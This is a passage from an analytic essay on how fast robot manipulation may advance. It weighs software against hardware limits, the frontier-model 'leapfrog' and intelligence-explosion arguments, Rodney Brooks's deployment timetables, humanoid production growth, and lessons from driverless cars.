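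The results since late 2025 favour Tedrake's view for slow household tasks. VLAs without force sensors have done several things that Holson thought would require such sensors, and they keep improving with more varied data. Park's prediction that the approach will fail therefore looks too strong, at least for this kind of work. But folding a shirt slowly is a poor test of force control. Agrawal's approach looks more promising for hammering a nail, or for any delicate job at human speed.

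A fair comparison would be to train a position-based VLA and a force-aware policy on the same robot for the same number of hours, then run both at increasing speeds. If the VLA started breaking things at half of human speed and the force-aware policy didn't, Agrawal and Park would have a much stronger case. If both failed at the same speed, the arm might be the limit.

### Is P3 true?

P3 is false. Robots that could already recognise the objects and had a workable order of steps still failed until their software learned to handle contact. They then became faster and more reliable through practice, with the same arms and cameras. Learning from few examples and handling unfamiliar objects are also algorithmic problems, and both remain partly unsolved.

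This doesn't prove that software matters more than hardware for every task. On Holson's first list, the gripper made two tasks impossible under the rules, and no policy could have fitted it into the sleeve. Developers also test new software on old robots much more often than they test old software on new robots, partly because a new gripper makes some of their recordings less useful. If Physical Intelligence fitted a narrower gripper and collected another eight hours of sock data, its robot might improve as much as it did from practice.

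## What the answer implies for forecasts

Copying a better control policy to another robot costs almost nothing, so if software is the main limit, one advance could improve every robot with a suitable body within days. AI that speeds up software research could then speed up robotics too. A better hand needs design, testing, factory tooling and a supply chain, and it improves existing robots only if their owners replace the old hand.

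*Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)*, part of the AI100 study (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), already predicted that companies would pool data from many homes to improve robots they had sold. But an advance that people can download may still spread slowly. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, partly because many businesses wait to see how it works for others, and he expects hardware to take longer. Chatbots spread much faster, but people already owned the phones and computers needed to use them, while hardly anyone owns a robot with arms.

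The forecast also depends on the task. If a person can already do a job by controlling an existing robot, better software could let the robot do it alone. A robot whose gripper won't fit inside a shirt sleeve needs a new gripper first.

### A sudden jump from general-purpose AI

Amelia Michael, who blogs as ameliakmichael, argues that robots could improve much faster than current trends suggest. A summary of her essay appeared in August 2026 as the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026). By frontier models she means the most capable general-purpose AI models. Her argument goes like this:

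1. The small vision-language models in today's robots are already good enough for their job, so better frontier models do little for robots now.
2. Above some threshold of capability, a frontier model could control robots itself or make their training far more effective.
3. Either route might need little new data from real robots.
4. Robots could then improve suddenly, so a forecast based on the present rate of data collection would be too slow.

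Direct control is demanding because a humanoid needs hundreds or thousands of corrections a second to stay upright. Michael thinks a frontier model is more likely to make the decisions and leave the movements to a VLA or a simpler controller. The frontier model might improve training by building more realistic simulators, working out the missing movements in existing videos, or inventing better learning methods.

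Michael gives no date or benchmark score for the threshold. For simulators, one sensible test is whether a policy trained in simulation works on a real robot without further data. Walking policies can already do this, but handling objects is harder. No model can determine from a video how slippery a particular mug is, but it may not need to, because a simulator can vary the friction during training, as OpenAI's did for the Rubik's cube.

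There is little evidence for a jump so far. Michael mentions Waddle Labs, a startup that wants language models to write control code for robots or call on smaller VLAs, but she doesn't know how well this works. Figure used only videos of people to train a robot to navigate, but it seems to have recorded those videos specially, and the robot's motion control came from teleoperation and simulation. Michael also notes that AI coding agents haven't yet dramatically sped up robotics, which may mean that progress depends on more real-world data.

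Frontier models can control real robots to some extent in tests. But the best one in Playground's tests finished only a tenth of the hardest tasks, and each success cost more than paying a person $25 an hour for four hours. That is well short of Michael's threshold, though a model could help train robots long before it was cheap enough to control them. Michael also accepts that ordinary VLA training might produce very capable robots first, in which case the jump would hardly matter.

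### Would a lack of data slow this down?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a more extreme scenario, in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves its own software inside data centres. This AI would at first lack data on most real-world jobs, but Forethought argues that it would soon catch up, because by then it would have invented learning algorithms that need no more examples than a person does.

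Those algorithms would probably work outside the data centre too. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, can master both games. The transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images and robot control.

Collecting the examples might not take long either. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience per job. Companies might refuse to share such data with an AI developer that also served their competitors, but Forethought expects exclusive deals to overcome this reluctance. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

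The head camera is the weak point for manual work because it doesn't record how hard a hand is gripping. A robot that learned as efficiently as a child could make up for this by practising. In 16 hours, 1,000 robots could together collect as many hours of experience as a four-year-old has had. They might learn less from it, because a child builds each skill on earlier ones.

The argument depends most on AI inventing such an efficient algorithm. Forethought admits it is unclear how much better language models have become at learning from limited data, and it relies on several other possible routes, such as AI-generated training data. If one of them works, Goldberg's target of 100,000 years of robot data will be far too high. But Forethought's estimate covers only the time AI would need to learn the work, not the time needed to build the robots.

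### Brooks's timetable

In September 2025 Brooks wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He based this on his rule of thumb that a technology needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to become cheap and reliable. He thought nobody had come close to demonstrating real dexterity, partly because robots lacked a rich sense of touch, so the ten years hadn't begun.

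*Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* explains that engineers need time to learn how a method fails outside the laboratory, and then many more years to prevent each failure from recurring. Some ideas take much longer. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks recalls contributing 40 years ago to a field that is now central to drones and mobile robots but took 30 years to start becoming practical.

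The rule fits some other cases fairly well. Amazon announced its Vulcan picking robot ten years after its first picking contest. In 2012 Brooks rode onto a highway and back in a forerunner of Waymo's driverless taxis. By May 2024 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

Brooks has also published dated forecasts since 2018 and scores them every year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that they have held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. His clearest miss, however, was too pessimistic. He expected no driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but by his own account a service that looked and felt like this was running in San Francisco eight years early. He doesn't fully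 count it, because people still help the cars remotely. Applying his ten-year rule to the 2012 ride would have given 2022, which was closer.

He also wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was not on course to run a real taxi service. By November Tesla had more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas, up from 42 in May, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

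His record looks better than it otherwise would because he often forecasts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a forecast still counts as correct if the event comes late or never happens. His forecast about humanoids has the same form. He also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

Physical Intelligence's household demonstrations in late 2025 could count as the start of the ten years, at least for robots with two-finger grippers. Under the rule, cheap, 99.9% reliable versions could then appear in late 2035 at the earliest. A company might make a profit sooner with a less reliable robot that asked a person for help, as Waymo's cars do. Brooks thinks the dexterity of working robots may improve markedly by 2036 while remaining "pathetic compared to human hands".

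### How fast hardware improves

Robot computers have improved much faster than most other hardware. Moravec's 1998 figure for robot programs and the ordinary arithmetic speed of Nvidia's Jetson Thor imply average growth of about 43% a year, or roughly 200-fold between 2010 and 2025, though the two measures aren't quite equivalent.

| | Change | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robot computers | 16,000 times as fast, 1998–2025 | +43% a year |
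| Figure's battery packs | 94% higher energy density over three generations | +39% per generation |
| Humanoid prices, as forecast by Morgan Stanley | $200,000 in 2024 to $50,000 by 2050 | −5% a year |

Software can improve in larger steps, as when Thomason and colleagues made arm planning about 500 times as fast on the same processor.

Prices for the cheapest robots have fallen much faster than Morgan Stanley's forecast for humanoid prices. Willow Garage's research robot reportedly cost more than a house in 2009, while Unitree was selling a humanoid for $16,000 by 2024. The two robots differ in strength and durability, so the comparison shows only that researchers can now buy a useful robot for far less.

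Production is still small. Robots In Life's *Rodney Brooks Has Been Right About Humanoid Hype for 40 Years* gives a figure of more than 15,000 humanoids shipped, apparently in all years combined. Suppose, as a rough starting point, that makers now produce 15,000 a year. The number of doublings needed to reach ten million a year is

log₂(10,000,000 / 15,000) ≈ 9.4

| Growth in yearly output | Time to reach ten million a year |
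|---|---|
| Doubling every six months | 4.7 years |
| Doubling every year | 9.4 years |
| 38% a year | 20 years |

The last rate is Brooks's figure for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total number of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years. He considers this very fast for a complex technology. The starting figure matters less than the growth rate, because if output is actually 30,000 a year, the makers need only one fewer doubling.

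Brooks also cites a humanoid company's chief executive who predicted that its robots would be in 10% of American homes by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, so the total number shipped would have to double about every five months.

The number of robots already built limits what a software breakthrough could achieve at first. If all 15,000 humanoids matched human workers and ran for 20 hours every day, they would do the work of about 60,000 people. Factories have far more ordinary robot arms, and some of those arms could use similar software if their owners added cameras and suitable grippers. Tesla could expand its driverless fleet quickly in part because it already mass-produced cars, but humanoid makers don't yet have factories on that scale.

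### Home robots and driverless cars

In 2016 Stone and colleagues suggested that new research on manipulation would be useful in homes "perhaps around 2025". That date was about right for demonstrations, since robots running Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model cleaned unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms in April 2025, but it was too early for products. According to Understanding AI, a couple of companies plan to put robots in homes by the end of 2026, but these deployments are likely to be small and some are likely to rely heavily on teleoperation.

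Most of the delay came from software and data, and companies now also have to make their robots reliable and safe enough for homes. A shortage of robot arms doesn't explain the delay, because the panel based its forecast on the cheap, safe arms that had already reached hundreds of laboratories.

Forecasts for driverless cars were bolder. Understanding AI gives three examples:

| Forecast | Due | Result by late 2026 |
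|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, aims to make sure his 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence (2015) | About 2020 | Most people still need one |
| Ford will mass-produce a car without a steering wheel (2016) | 2021 | Nobody can buy a fully self-driving car |
| Driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides in the US (2016) | 2021 | Driverless taxis serve only some cities |

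Brooks has tracked 20 similar predictions by executives, and all 18 that have come due were wrong.

Waymo now operates in 15 markets and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024, but it has fallen behind its own forecast. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In mid-November it was still reporting "over half a million", according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Its weekly driverless miles had risen by about 50% since the second quarter, so rides may have grown too. But Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger.

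Hardware probably caused little of the delay in developing self-driving cars, because cars already had dependable motors, brakes and steering. The biggest obstacle was writing software that could handle the huge variety of unusual situations on real roads. Waymo still has this problem. It recalled vehicles in May 2026 after floodwater washed one off a road in San Antonio. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California acted in November after three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone.

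Deployment has caused further delays because companies need permits, large fleets and staff to help cars that get stuck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, quoted in Understanding AI, write that robot manipulation now "feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars". Waymo took about 11 years to get from that stage to its present service. At the same pace, robots would be doing a wide range of manual jobs in a limited number of places by about 2037. They could get there sooner because companies can start with less reliable machines, since a dropped plate is much less dangerous than a car crash. But humanoid makers still have to develop durable machines and the factories to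 build them, which carmakers already had.
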